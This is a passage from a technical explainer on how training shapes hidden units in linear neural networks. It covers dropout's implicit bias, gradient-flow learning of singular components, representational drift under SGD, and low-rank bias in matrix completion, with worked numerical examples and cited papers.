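Nested dropout favours the singular components because it deletes units in a fixed order. Ordinary dropout, which deletes units independently, also gives some rotations a lower loss than others, but it favours very different rotations.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs. Training keeps each unit with probability θ and divides the activity of the kept units by θ, so that the average output stays the same. The random factor on each unit then has variance λ = (1 − θ)/θ. Since the units vary independently, the expected error rises by

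λ(|w_1|²|r_1|² + |w_2|²|r_2|² + ...).

Each term in the brackets is the error from deleting one unit, so dropout penalises the sum of these errors. The table compares this penalty with the two earlier objectives in the worked example.

| Factorisation | Unequal weight penalties | Error with unit 1 alone | Dropout penalty, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6p_1 + 6p_2 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 6p_1 + 2p_2 | 1 | 10 |
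| B, units swapped | 2p_1 + 6p_2 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 4p_1 + 4p_2 | 4 | 8 |

Dropout favours factorisation C, in which each unit carries half of both components. For a fixed sum of the products |w||r|, the sum of their squares is smallest when the products are equal, and the sum of the products can't be less than the sum of the strengths. The best network therefore has equal products that add up to the sum of the strengths. In factorisation A the products are also equal, but each is √5, so they add up to 4.47 instead of 4.

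Mianjy and colleagues proved that all the units have equal products at every global minimum, and that every map has a network that reaches this minimum. Among the networks with the smallest possible weights, the dropout penalty is greatest when each unit carries one singular component, however many components there are. In the worked example, rotating the hidden layer by t from B gives a penalty of λ(8 + 2 cos² 2t), which is greatest at t = 0, where each unit carries one component.

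This result also shows how random deletion divides several components among the units, which the single-output result of Ziyin and colleagues left open. The units contribute equally but need not be copies of one another, as C shows. Dropout also shrinks the map. If training deletes each unit 20 percent of the time, λ is 0.25, the best strengths in the worked example fall from 3 and 1 to 2.6 and 0.6, and each unit's product is 1.6.

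In an experiment with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, Mianjy and colleagues tracked how much the products differed between units. The differences fell quickly towards zero, and fell faster with more dropout. Training can therefore make the products equal, at least in networks of this size.

Except in very small networks, however, equal products do not identify the units. For n units and an invertible map, rotations of the hidden units have n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, and equality imposes only n − 1 conditions on them. With two units, this leaves a finite number of choices. With 100 units, 4,851 of the 4,950 dimensions remain free. Each unit's read vector can also be multiplied by any nonzero factor if its write vector is divided by the same factor. Dropout therefore favours a set of hidden bases rather than a single one, and the singular basis is not in that set.

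### Architectures that prevent mixing

The hidden basis can change only if the connections can carry the mixed signals. Removing connections or making them share weights can therefore identify units without a penalty term.

In a diagonal linear network with one output, hidden unit i receives only input i. Mixing two units would make one of them depend on a second input, so the only way to change the weights without changing the map is to multiply a unit's incoming weight by some factor and divide its outgoing weight by the same factor. If the map is 3x_1 + 4x_2, one unit must contribute 3x_1 and the other 4x_2. This map has rank one, and its only singular component has input direction (0.6, 0.8) and singular value 5. The architecture determines what each unit contributes, but neither unit carries the component, because it depends on both inputs.

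More general patterns of missing connections work similarly. Suppose the rank of the map equals the number of hidden units, so that any two solutions differ by a change of hidden basis G. Unit 1's read vector is determined up to scale if the other units' read vectors are linearly independent on the inputs that unit 1 cannot read. Adding any nonzero combination of them to unit 1's read vector would then create a forbidden connection. If this holds for every unit, G must be diagonal, and the write vectors are also determined up to scale.

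For the map [[2, 1], [1, 2]], if unit 1 reads only x_1 and unit 2 reads only x_2, the network must be Network A, up to scale. If unit 2 may read both inputs while unit 1 still reads only x_1, part of the freedom returns. Unit 2 must still write along (1, 2), because it alone responds to x_2. But its weight on x_1 can take any value, as long as unit 1's write vector changes to compensate.

The test concerns exact solutions. When inputs are strongly correlated, a unit can approximate an input it lacks from those it has, as in Bürgin and colleagues' missing-pixel example. The forbidden mixtures then add very little error.

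Convolutional networks restrict mixing by sharing weights. In a linear convolutional network with one channel, each layer slides a short filter along a signal, and every unit in the layer applies the same filter at a different position. Applying two filters in turn is equivalent to applying one longer filter, whose entries are the coefficients of a product of polynomials. For example, the filters (1, 2) and (1, 3) combine into (1, 5, 6), because

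(1 + 2z)(1 + 3z) = 1 + 5z + 6z².

Polynomials factor uniquely, so a network with two filters of length two can compute (1, 5, 6) only with the filters (1, 2) and (1, 3), in either order and up to scale. Two such filters cannot compute (1, 0, 1), because 1 + z² has no real factors of degree one. If the first filter has length three and the second has length two, their product is a cubic, and when it has three distinct real roots, there are three possible factors for the second layer. In each case, there are only finitely many choices of filters, apart from scale.

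The units again differ from the singular components. On a signal that wraps around at its ends, the singular components of a convolution are waves that span the whole signal, while each hidden unit here takes input from two neighbouring points. The identification also requires a single channel. If a layer computes several filtered signals, one can mix them with an invertible matrix at every position and undo the mixing in the next layer.

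### Non-negative and sparse activity

Limits on the units' activity can have the same effect as limits on their connections. If the inputs can take any non-negative values and hidden activity must never be negative, every entry of every read vector must be non-negative. Factorisations A and C satisfy this, but B does not, because its second unit reads the difference between the inputs. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if they are never both nonzero in the same entry, so non-negative units can carry separate singular components only when those components read separate sets of inputs.

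Since A and C both remain possible, non-negativity does not identify the units by itself. The result of Zhou and Klindt for nonlinear classifiers also requires small activity with a fixed variance, and a linear example shows how the combination works. Let z_1 and z_2 be independent causes with an exponential distribution, so that both are non-negative with mean 1 and variance 1. Compare three units with variance 1:

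- z_1 has a mean of 1 and an average squared activity of 2.
- (z_1 + z_2)/√2 has a mean of 1.41 and an average squared activity of 3.
- (z_1 − z_2)/√2 has a mean of 0 and an average squared activity of 1.

If small activity were the only criterion, a unit representing the difference between causes would be favored. Non-negativity rules that unit out, and a unit representing a single cause then has the least activity. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments, units were slow to align with single causes, much as in linear autoencoders, even where their theorem predicted alignment. Weight decay and other activation functions sped this up considerably.

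When only a few causes are active at once, a separate sparse decomposition of the hidden activity can recover them even if the hidden units are not aligned with them. Zhou and Klindt's condition for this recovery depends only on which vectors the measurement matrix maps to zero. An invertible change of hidden basis does not alter those vectors, so the condition does not depend on which basis training produces.

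The features such a decomposition finds still have no fixed order. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) addresses this by applying nested dropout to sparse autoencoders, which have more hidden units than inputs but activate only a few units at a time. However, *PCAE* (2026) notes that unequal penalties and modified losses, which recover the principal components exactly in linear autoencoders, do not extend to nonlinear ones.

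## How does gradient descent learn the components, and what sets each unit's weights?

Starting from small random weights, gradient descent learns the singular components of the map roughly one at a time, strongest first. The starting weights mostly determine the mixture of components that each hidden unit carries. Both results come from the same pair of equations.

Suppose the inputs are whitened and the loss is half the average squared error. Let t be the number of steps times the learning rate (the size of each step), and let E = Σ_yx − W_2 W_1 be the part of the best map that the network has not yet learned. In the limit of small steps, a two-layer network follows

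dW_1/dt = W_2^T E and dW_2/dt = E W_1^T.

Each matrix changes at a rate that depends on the other, so if both are small, both change slowly even when the error is large.

### What training cannot change

By the product rule, W_1 W_1^T changes at the rate

W_2^T E W_1^T + W_1 E^T W_2.

The rate of change of W_2^T W_2 consists of the same two terms in the opposite order, so the difference W_1 W_1^T − W_2^T W_2 stays constant throughout training. The proof doesn't use the formula for E, so the inputs don't need to be whitened. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, note that the law holds for any loss function, and that in a deeper network it holds for every pair of neighbouring layers.

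The i-th diagonal entry of this matrix is |r_i|² − |w_i|², unit i's squared incoming weight minus its squared outgoing weight. If a unit's squared incoming weight starts at 0.05 and its squared outgoing weight at 0.02, the difference will still be 0.03 when both have grown to more than 1. The off-diagonal entries, r_i · r_j − w_i · w_j for each pair of units, also stay constant.

When all the starting weights are small, these differences start close to zero and stay there, so the weights are nearly balanced at the end of training. Gradient flow therefore ends near a minimum-weight-norm solution even though the loss contains no penalty on the weights. With weight decay at rate γ, the differences shrink in proportion to e^(−2γt) instead of staying constant.

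The conservation law removes as much freedom as a penalty on large weights does. For an invertible map in a network of constant width n, the conserved matrix is symmetric, so it fixes n(n + 1)/2 numbers. The remaining freedom has the same dimension as the rotations of the hidden layer, so something other than the law must select the rotation.

### The learning curve of a component

Take the singular value decomposition of Σ_yx, which for whitened inputs is also that of the best map. For component k, let p_k = W_1 v_k and q_k = W_2^T u_k. Each is a list with one number per hidden unit: p_k contains the units' responses to the input direction v_k, and q_k contains the strengths with which they write along u_k. In these terms the first equation becomes

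dp_k/dt = s_k q_k − [(q_1 · p_k) q_1 + (q_2 · p_k) q_2 + ...],

and the equation for q_k is the same with p and q exchanged. The first term makes p_k and q_k reinforce each other. The bracket makes different components compete if they use overlapping directions in the hidden layer.

Saxe and colleagues avoided the competition by choosing special starting weights. They made p_k and q_k point along the same hidden direction h_k, with the directions for different components perpendicular. Weights that start this way stay this way, and only the lengths c of p_k and d of q_k change:

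dc/dt = d(s − cd) and dd/dt = c(s − cd).

The strength of the component in the learned map is a = cd. If the layers are balanced, c = d and

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Its solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a_0),

where a_0 is the starting strength. The component reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/a_0 − 1)/(2s). For the map [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with both components starting at 0.001, this gives 1.33 for the component of strength 3 and 3.45 for the component of strength 1.

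| t | Stronger component | Weaker component | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 7.98 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Smaller starting weights make the steps in the error more distinct. A component takes a time of ln(81)/(2s) to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength, regardless of its starting strength. This is 0.73 for the stronger component and 2.20 for the weaker one. The wait before this growth, however, increases without limit as the starting weights shrink. If both components start at 10^-6, they reach half strength at 2.49 and 6.91, and the error falls only from 1.00 to 0.96 between t = 3.5 and t = 5. During this plateau the network is close to a saddle point, where it has learned some components fully and others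 hardly at all.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show in the *Supplementary Information* to their 2019 paper that a network with a single weight matrix learns all components at the same relative rate. Each component's strength a follows da/dt = s − a, where s is its final value, so from a start near zero every component reaches half strength at about t = 0.69, without plateaus. A deep network learns stronger components first because it multiplies two matrices, so in their four-item task it learns general features before specific ones.

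Setting the special starting weights requires knowing the answer in advance, but the predicted curves are useful without them. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units, starting from small random weights, to associate 32 inputs with 1,000 features each. The predicted curves approximated the simulated ones reasonably well. They were also close for a tanh network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

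### Where a unit's mixture comes from

With random starting weights, p_k and q_k do not begin in the same direction. While the learned map is still small, however, one can ignore the bracket in the equation above, which leaves

dp_k/dt = s_k q_k and dq_k/dt = s_k p_k.

Adding the equations shows that p_k + q_k grows in proportion to e^(s_k t). Subtracting them shows that p_k − q_k shrinks in proportion to e^(−s_k t). Before long, p_k and q_k are therefore almost equal, and both point along their starting sum,

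m_k = W_1(0) v_k + W_2(0)^T u_k.

Unit i's entry in this list is r_i(0) · v_k + w_i(0) · u_k. A unit whose entry happens to be relatively large, whether positive or negative, will carry a large share of the component.

The starting sums for different components are usually not perpendicular, but in a balanced solution the hidden directions must be. When the strengths are well separated, the strongest component grows first and takes the direction of m_1. The part of the second component that lies along m_1 then decays at the rate s_1 − s_2, while the perpendicular part grows at the rate s_2. The second component therefore ends up along the part of m_2 perpendicular to m_1, the third along the part of m_3 perpendicular to the first two components' directions, and so on.

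For example, suppose the two units of a network that learns [[2, 1], [1, 2]] start with these weights, all multiplied by some very small number:

| | Reads at start | Writes at start | Sum | Reads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1.40, 0.56) |
| Unit 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.17, 1.30) |

The stronger component has u = v = (0.71, 0.71), so m_1 is proportional to (4, 3), and its hidden direction is (0.8, 0.6). For the weaker component, m_2 is proportional to (2, −1). Subtracting the part that lies along the first hidden direction leaves (1.2, −1.6), which gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). Unit 1 ends up with 64 percent of the stronger component and 36 percent of the weaker one, and unit 2 has the reverse. Swapping the units' starting weights would also swap these shares.

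*On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) states a closely related result for a linear model that learns without labels. In that model, training from any small start closely follows an aligned solution found by applying a QR factorisation to the starting weights. This factorisation performs the same successive subtraction. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) compares early training steps in low-rank matrix reconstruction, a similar problem, to a power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the matrix's strongest directions dominate.

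Rotating the hidden layer's starting weights rotates the entire gradient flow trajectory in the same way. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance within each layer, every rotation of them is equally likely, so every rotation of the final hidden layer is equally likely too. Training therefore does not favor the singular basis over any other.

### When the starting sum is a poor guide

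The subtraction rule holds only if the first component is fully learned before the second becomes large. If their strengths are close, the overlap decays slowly and the components influence each other while both are growing. If their strengths are exactly equal, neither has priority, and the starting weights still determine the units but by a different rule. When those weights are very small, the components' hidden directions move to the perpendicular pair jointly closest to m_1 and m_2.

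The argument also fails if a starting sum is zero. This happens when a balanced network that has learned W is then retrained to learn −W. Each u_k changes sign, so the two parts of m_k cancel exactly. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, call this task reversal learning. In theory, the balanced network moves to a saddle point and stays there. In simulations, rounding errors move it off the saddle point, but only after a very long delay. A network with a suitable imbalance between its layers learns the reversed task without getting stuck.

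The same starting sums appear in the exact solution that Dominé and colleagues derive for balanced networks. But their solution tracks the inner products between the weights, which do not change when the hidden layer is rotated. They recover the weight matrices only up to such a rotation, so their theorem alone does not determine a particular unit's weights.

### Alignment before the error falls

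The time p_k and q_k take to line up is about 1/s_k, regardless of the size of the starting weights. Learning the component takes longer when the starting weights are smaller, because the component must grow from its starting strength. If the weights start small enough, the hidden layer therefore takes on its final structure before the error has changed much. Atanasov and colleagues call this "silent alignment".

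Suppose a two-layer network has one output and must learn the function sβ · x, where β is a vector of length one. The conservation law keeps W_1 close to a matrix of rank one, and early training turns its rows towards β. Each unit's input weights are then a multiple of β, and the units differ only in the size and sign of their weights. For the rest of training, the neural tangent kernel grows without otherwise changing. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another.

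With several outputs, the slowest component must align before the fastest one is learned. The worked example barely meets this condition when the strengths start at 0.001, because the weaker component takes about 1 unit of time to align and the stronger one is half learned at 1.33. In networks with three or more weight matrices, smaller starting weights delay both alignment and learning by a similar factor. Alignment still came before learning in simulations by Atanasov and colleagues.

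Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the target function by about t = 50, but its size and the loss did not begin to change noticeably until around t = 300. A larger image network trained with Adam also showed signs of early alignment. The effect weakened as the input data became less white.

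### Unequal layers and lazy learning

So far the two layers have had nearly equal weights. If d² − c² = κ instead, then c² + d² = √(κ² + 4a²), and the strength of a component follows

da/dt = √(κ² + 4a²) (s − a).

Setting κ = 0 gives the logistic equation again. When κ is much larger than s, the square root is almost constant, and the component approaches its final strength exponentially at the rate |κ|. In the worked example with κ = 10, both components reach half strength at about t = 0.07, so they no longer have a useful ordering.

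Dominé and colleagues solve the dynamics for networks in which W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T = κI, meaning that every hidden unit has the same imbalance κ and the imbalance between any two different units is zero. They assume whitened inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output. LeCun initialisation, a common way of choosing random starting weights, comes close to satisfying the imbalance condition in very wide networks.

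Their solutions connect two regimes that researchers usually treat separately. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network's output is almost linear in them, and the neural tangent kernel stays nearly constant. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the hidden layer's representation changes to fit the task. The best-known influence on the regime is the size of the starting weights, but a large difference in size between the layers' weights can produce lazy learning even if one layer starts small.

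A large positive κ means that the second layer starts with large weights, and these hardly move. The final first layer is then approximately

W_1 ≈ W_2(0)^T W / κ.

Each unit keeps its starting write vector, and training fits the read vector to that write vector, so the unit again inherits its weights from the start, but more directly than before. In the worked example with κ = 10, the total squared weight is 21.9, compared with 8 for balanced weights. Dominé and colleagues show that, in networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, this larger total makes unbalanced solutions more sensitive to noise in the weights.

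In this regime, the directions that matter for the task remain visible in the small first layer. For κ = 10, the two components have squared strengths of 0.83 and 0.10 in that layer, and nearly equal squared strengths of 10.83 and 10.10 in the second. If both layers instead start with large, independent random weights, Dominé and colleagues find no task structure in either.

Intermediate cases mix the regimes. A component much weaker than κ grows exponentially, while one much stronger than κ speeds up once its strength exceeds about κ/2. If the network has more inputs than hidden units and starts with a large first layer, its starting read vectors cover only part of the input space, and adjusting the second layer cannot make the network respond to anything outside that part. Such a network learns lazily at first but must eventually turn its read vectors. Dominé and colleagues call this a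 delayed rich regime.

Two other papers also do not require exact balance. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) gives a relaxed balance condition under which the learned map's evolution depends only on its current value and the starting weights. The equation with κ above is a simple case, since it contains a and κ but not c or d separately. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) gives explicit solutions for ordinary Gaussian starting weights, with no balance condition, in a family of models that includes two-layer linear networks.

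### Correlated inputs

If the inputs are not whitened, E becomes Σ_yx − W_2 W_1 Σ_xx. The second term is negligible at first, so the hidden layer aligns with the components of Σ_yx, which can differ from those of W.

In the simplest case, the input directions of W are also the directions along which the inputs vary independently. If the inputs have variance λ along a component's direction, balanced training gives da/dt = 2λa(s − a). The order of learning then depends on sλ, the component's strength in Σ_yx, not on s alone.

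In general, the directions also have to turn. Atanasov and colleagues found that with one output, the read vectors first align with Σ_xx β and later turn to β while the error is falling. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar path in a network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units, where learning first ran mainly along one direction, then turned sharply and continued along another.

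In the earlier example with input variances of 4 and 1, the units' read vectors turn by about 29 degrees while the network learns its first component. Starting from very small weights, they first line up with (0.98, 0.20), the top input direction of Σ_yx. They then turn toward (0.76, 0.65) as the network approaches the best rank-one map, which reads along that direction. Even then they do not match the top input direction of W, which is (0.71, 0.71), so a network stopped on this plateau would not contain the first singular component of the map it would finally learn.

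### Large steps

The conservation law is exact only for infinitely small steps. For one component and a learning rate η, an ordinary gradient step multiplies the imbalance c² − d² by

1 − η²(s − a)².

Each small step multiplies the imbalance by a factor so close to 1 that the imbalance hardly changes before the error disappears. Large steps can change the imbalance considerably if they keep the error from settling.

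Near a solution, gradient descent is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, a limit called the edge of stability. For one component the curvature is c² + d², which is smallest when the layers are balanced. Suppose the target strength is s = 1 and training starts at c = 2 and d = 0.45. The nearby solution with c = 2 and d = 0.5 is stable only for η below 0.47. With η = 0.6, the strength overshoots its target repeatedly for about ten steps, and each overshoot reduces the imbalance until the curvature is low enough for the weights to settle. They settle at c = 1.40 and d = 0.71, which gives the same map as the nearby solution but with the layers closer to balance.

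Even a balanced solution becomes unstable when η exceeds 1/s. In the worked example with η = 0.35, if the stronger component's weights are aligned and balanced, its strength ends up alternating between about 2.3 and 3.6, while the weaker component converges to 1. Steps this large can make the layers more balanced, but they do not favour any rotation of the hidden units, because rotating the hidden basis rotates an ordinary gradient step of any size in the same way.

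### Why single units can drift after training

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from one example or a small batch, so its steps are noisy. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise usually slows learning but preserves the plateaus and the order in which components are learned. Their formula for a balanced two-layer network trained on labels without errors predicts that the noise in a component's strength is greatest when the component is half learned, then falls to zero as the error disappears. Their derivation assumes aligned and balanced weights, but simulations behaved similarly when these assumptions held only roughly.

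If some error remains on individual examples, the weights keep moving after the average loss has stopped falling. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a linear network trained with weight decay to reproduce its inputs. Its hidden layer is at least as wide as its input, and training continues indefinitely, one example at a time. The decay makes the learned map slightly too small, so every example leaves an error. The solutions differ only by rotations of the hidden layer, and the weights gradually drift among them.

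The noise causes the drift indirectly. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither the output for any example nor the size of the weights. At a solution, the gradient for each example is therefore perpendicular to the rotations, so to first order a step cannot move the weights along the set of solutions. But the noise pushes the weights slightly off this set, and from there the next steps can have a small component along it. The average gradient corrects movement away from the set, but nothing corrects movement along it, so that movement builds up into a random walk.

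For n independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov find that the hidden pattern for a given input changes direction at the rate

D = η³ γ⁴ (n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)),

where D is half the average squared angle per step. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times faster, and doubling a small weight decay makes it about sixteen times faster. Without weight decay the rate is zero, because the network can then fit every example exactly. This agrees with Corlouer and colleagues, who find that gradient noise is zero at a global minimum if the labels contain no noise.

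The formula also implies that the drift can be very slow. With 10 inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and weight decay of 0.04, values that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used in simulations, a pattern would need about 200 billion steps to turn by roughly one radian. They measured drift rates by averaging over more than 10,000 simulated runs. In a run of ordinary length with these settings, a unit's starting weights would predict its final role much better than the drift would.

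They also found that an input's hidden pattern drifts more slowly when that input appears more often than the others. This matches experiments on the olfactory cortex in which the neural response to a familiar smell changed less over time. Learning noise is therefore a possible cause of drift in the brain, but so is noise in the synapses themselves.

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, extended the analysis to other networks and learning rules. An autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer drifts even without weight decay, because it cannot reproduce its whole input. Suppose p hidden units represent p directions of variance 1, and the remaining n − p input directions have a small variance ε. The rate is then approximately

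η³ ε² (p − 1)(n − p) / 32.

The inputs that the network discards cause the drift in its representation of the inputs it keeps. Drift is zero when p = 1, because a single hidden unit has nothing to mix with, and when p = n, because the network discards nothing. Pashakhanloo observed the same rise and fall with images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions. With independent noise added to the weights, drift instead keeps increasing as the hidden layer gets wider. Experimenters could in principle use this difference to distinguish the two causes.

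For supervised linear networks with weight decay, the rate again increases with the variance and number of irrelevant inputs. These results show that ordinary training can cause random movement, which Braun and colleagues imposed in the random walks that made a fixed decoder fail.

In the linear networks, long-term drift rotates the hidden layer, which changes what single units do but preserves the representational similarity matrix, apart from small fluctuations. Drift also preserves the matrix in some nonlinear networks, but not in all. When Pashakhanloo trained a small nonlinear network to report a position on a ring, its units exchanged preferred positions over time while the matrix stayed stable. In the ReLU autoencoders of *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), continued training with weight decay changed the matrix too, and neither the long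 training nor repeated random starts led to a single matrix.

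## Does gradient descent favour maps with few components?

When many maps fit the training data equally well, the training rule determines both the map and the hidden layer. Gradient descent from small weights usually leads to a map with few strong components, and this tendency is more pronounced in deeper networks. Researchers first tried to explain it as a preference for maps with small norms, but counterexamples showed that no norm can explain it in general.

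The standard test is matrix completion, in which a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and must predict the rest. Observing the entry in row i and column j is the same as training on an input whose only nonzero coordinate is the j-th and comparing only output i with its target. Matrix sensing is a more general problem in which each measurement is a weighted sum of entries. Cohen and Razin point out that it includes ordinary linear regression as a special case.

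Take the matrix [[1, 2], [2, ?]]. Any number in the last position fits the data, and three different principles give three different answers:

| Missing entry | Strengths | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 and 1.56 | Frobenius norm |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | nuclear norm (the sum of the strengths) |
| 4 | 5 and 0 | rank |

When a single weight matrix is trained from zero, the missing entry stays at zero because it does not affect the error. In a network with two or more matrices, training can change the missing entry, because the weights that produce the observed entries also produce the missing one.

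### Why strong components grow faster

In a balanced network with L weight matrices, each matrix carries a component of strength s with strength s^(1/L). The gradient for one matrix contains the other L − 1 matrices as factors, which multiply it by s^((L−1)/L). The resulting change in that matrix affects the map through the same L − 1 matrices, which multiply it by s^((L−1)/L) again. Adding the contributions of all L matrices gives

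ds/dt = L s^(2−2/L) g.

Here g is the rate at which the loss would fall if only the component's strength increased. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved this equation for a broad class of losses in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. For L = 1 the factor in front of g is 1, so a component's current strength has no effect on its growth. For L = 2 the factor is 2s, as in the logistic equation for whitened inputs. The directions u and v usually turn during training too, and can stop only when they line up with the singular directions of the gradient.

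An example with a single measurement shows the effect of depth. Suppose the only constraint from the data is 3w_11 + w_22 = 3, and the map starts as a small multiple of the identity. The map stays diagonal, and g is always three times as large for the first component as for the second.

| Weight matrices | First strength at the end | Second, starting from 0.001 | Second, starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
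| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0029 | 0.0000033 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0022 | 0.0000022 |

With two matrices, when the first component has grown by a factor of 1,000, the second has grown by the cube root of that factor, 10. With three matrices, the second component grows to at most about 3.4 times its starting strength, however strong the first becomes. With four, the limit is 2.25 times.

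Arora and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, and on a set of film ratings. Each strength grew slowly at first and then quickly. With three matrices instead of two, the change was more abrupt and the final map had effectively lower rank. Cohen and Razin describe how engineers use this effect by adding linear layers to a nonlinear network during training so that they can compress its weight matrices afterwards.

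### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues began the debate with *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). They trained two-layer factorisations to reconstruct a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so infinitely many fit the 300 measurements. Even when the hidden layer was wide enough to represent any of them, gradient descent from small weights recovered the original matrix accurately. They conjectured that, as the step size and the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient descent finds the fitting map with the smallest nuclear norm.

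The conjecture was attractive because the smallest total squared weight that can produce a map in a two-layer network is twice the map's nuclear norm. If the conjecture were true, gradient descent from near zero would act like a vanishingly small amount of weight decay. The conservation law keeps the weights nearly as small as possible for whatever map the network reaches, but another map that fits the data might need smaller weights, so the law doesn't prove the conjecture.

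Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for symmetric measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in any order. Such matrices share a set of perpendicular axes. If the map starts as a multiple of the identity, its strengths along these axes grow or shrink exponentially, and as the starting weights approach zero, the map keeps strength only along the axes with the fastest overall growth. The single measurement in the table above is the simplest case. Measurements of individual entries often do not commute, so the proof leaves many completion problems open.

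Arora and colleagues then extended the proof to any number of layers. In the commuting case, the limit minimises the nuclear norm at every depth, and they constructed examples in which it is not even a local minimum of the sum of s^p for any p between 0 and 1. The result was puzzling because weight decay in a network with L matrices penalises the sum of s^(2/L), which favours low rank more strongly as L grows, and one might expect small starting weights to have a similar effect.

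Arora and colleagues' experiments, however, did show an effect of depth. They trained networks of two, three and four weight matrices to reconstruct 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from some of their entries. Given many entries, all the networks recovered the matrix, as did nuclear-norm minimisation. Given fewer entries, the networks reconstructed the matrix better than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and the deeper ones did best. Compared with the map of smallest nuclear norm, the networks' maps had a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that equals 2 for two equal strengths and about 1.75 for strengths of 3 and 1. Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm could describe this behaviour. Earlier experiments had not settled the question because, with enough data, the map of lowest rank and the map of smallest nuclear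 norm are often the same.

### A case in which every norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, answered the question with the two-by-two matrix [[x, 1], [1, 0]], where x is the missing entry. The determinant is −1 for every x, so the product of the two singular values is always 1 and no completion has rank one. If x = 0, both singular values are 1. If x = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1. The matrix therefore approaches rank one only as x grows without limit, whereas keeping any norm small requires x to stay within some fixed range.

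In a balanced network with at least two matrices, gradient flow cannot change the sign of the determinant. By the equation above, the rate of change of a component's strength falls to zero as the strength approaches zero, so it never reaches zero. If the determinant starts positive, w_11 w_22 must remain greater than w_12 w_21. As the network fits the data, w_12 and w_21 approach 1 and w_22 approaches 0, so w_11 must become very large. If every observed entry is within e of its target, the size of w_11 is at least (1 − e)²/e. This bound is 8.1 for e = 0.1, 98 for e = 0.01 and 998 for e = 0.001.

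With common random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time, however small the weights are. A negative determinant can lead to the opposite result. For example, if the map starts as a small positive multiple of [[0, 1], [1, 0]], the missing entry stays at zero, and the network reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The example is unusual because no rank-one matrix fits the data. If the last entry is 0.01 instead of 0, a missing entry of 100 gives a rank-one fit, and the norm is large but finite. Razin and Cohen prove that the effect fades gradually as the last entry moves away from zero. Their proof that the error reaches zero covers only two-layer networks that start from a multiple of the identity, though the error also fell towards zero in their experiments with other depths and random weights. Their theorem rules out every norm as a general explanation,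 but one example cannot show that gradient descent always minimises rank.

### Adding one component at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, proposed a procedure called greedy low-rank learning in place of a norm. It starts from the zero map, adds a tiny rank-one term in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and trains this term until the gradient is zero. If the map still does not fit the data, the procedure adds another tiny term in the new best direction and trains all the terms together, so the earlier ones can still change direction. It stops when the loss reaches its minimum.

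For the matrix [[1, 2], [2, ?]], the best direction at the start is the top singular component of [[1, 2], [2, 0]], whose input and output directions are both (0.79, 0.62). As this component grows, it turns towards (0.45, 0.89), and it fits all three known entries when its strength reaches 5. The error is then zero, so a second component does not grow. The learned map fills the missing entry with 4, which does not minimise the nuclear norm.

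Li and colleagues use a more extreme version of this example, with 100 in place of 2. The smallest nuclear norm is then 200, but training from very small weights leads to the rank-one solution, whose nuclear norm is 10,001. They write the problem as a symmetric four-by-four matrix, which doubles both numbers. Their example refutes the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues with a finite solution, whereas Razin and Cohen's example relies on an entry that grows without bound.

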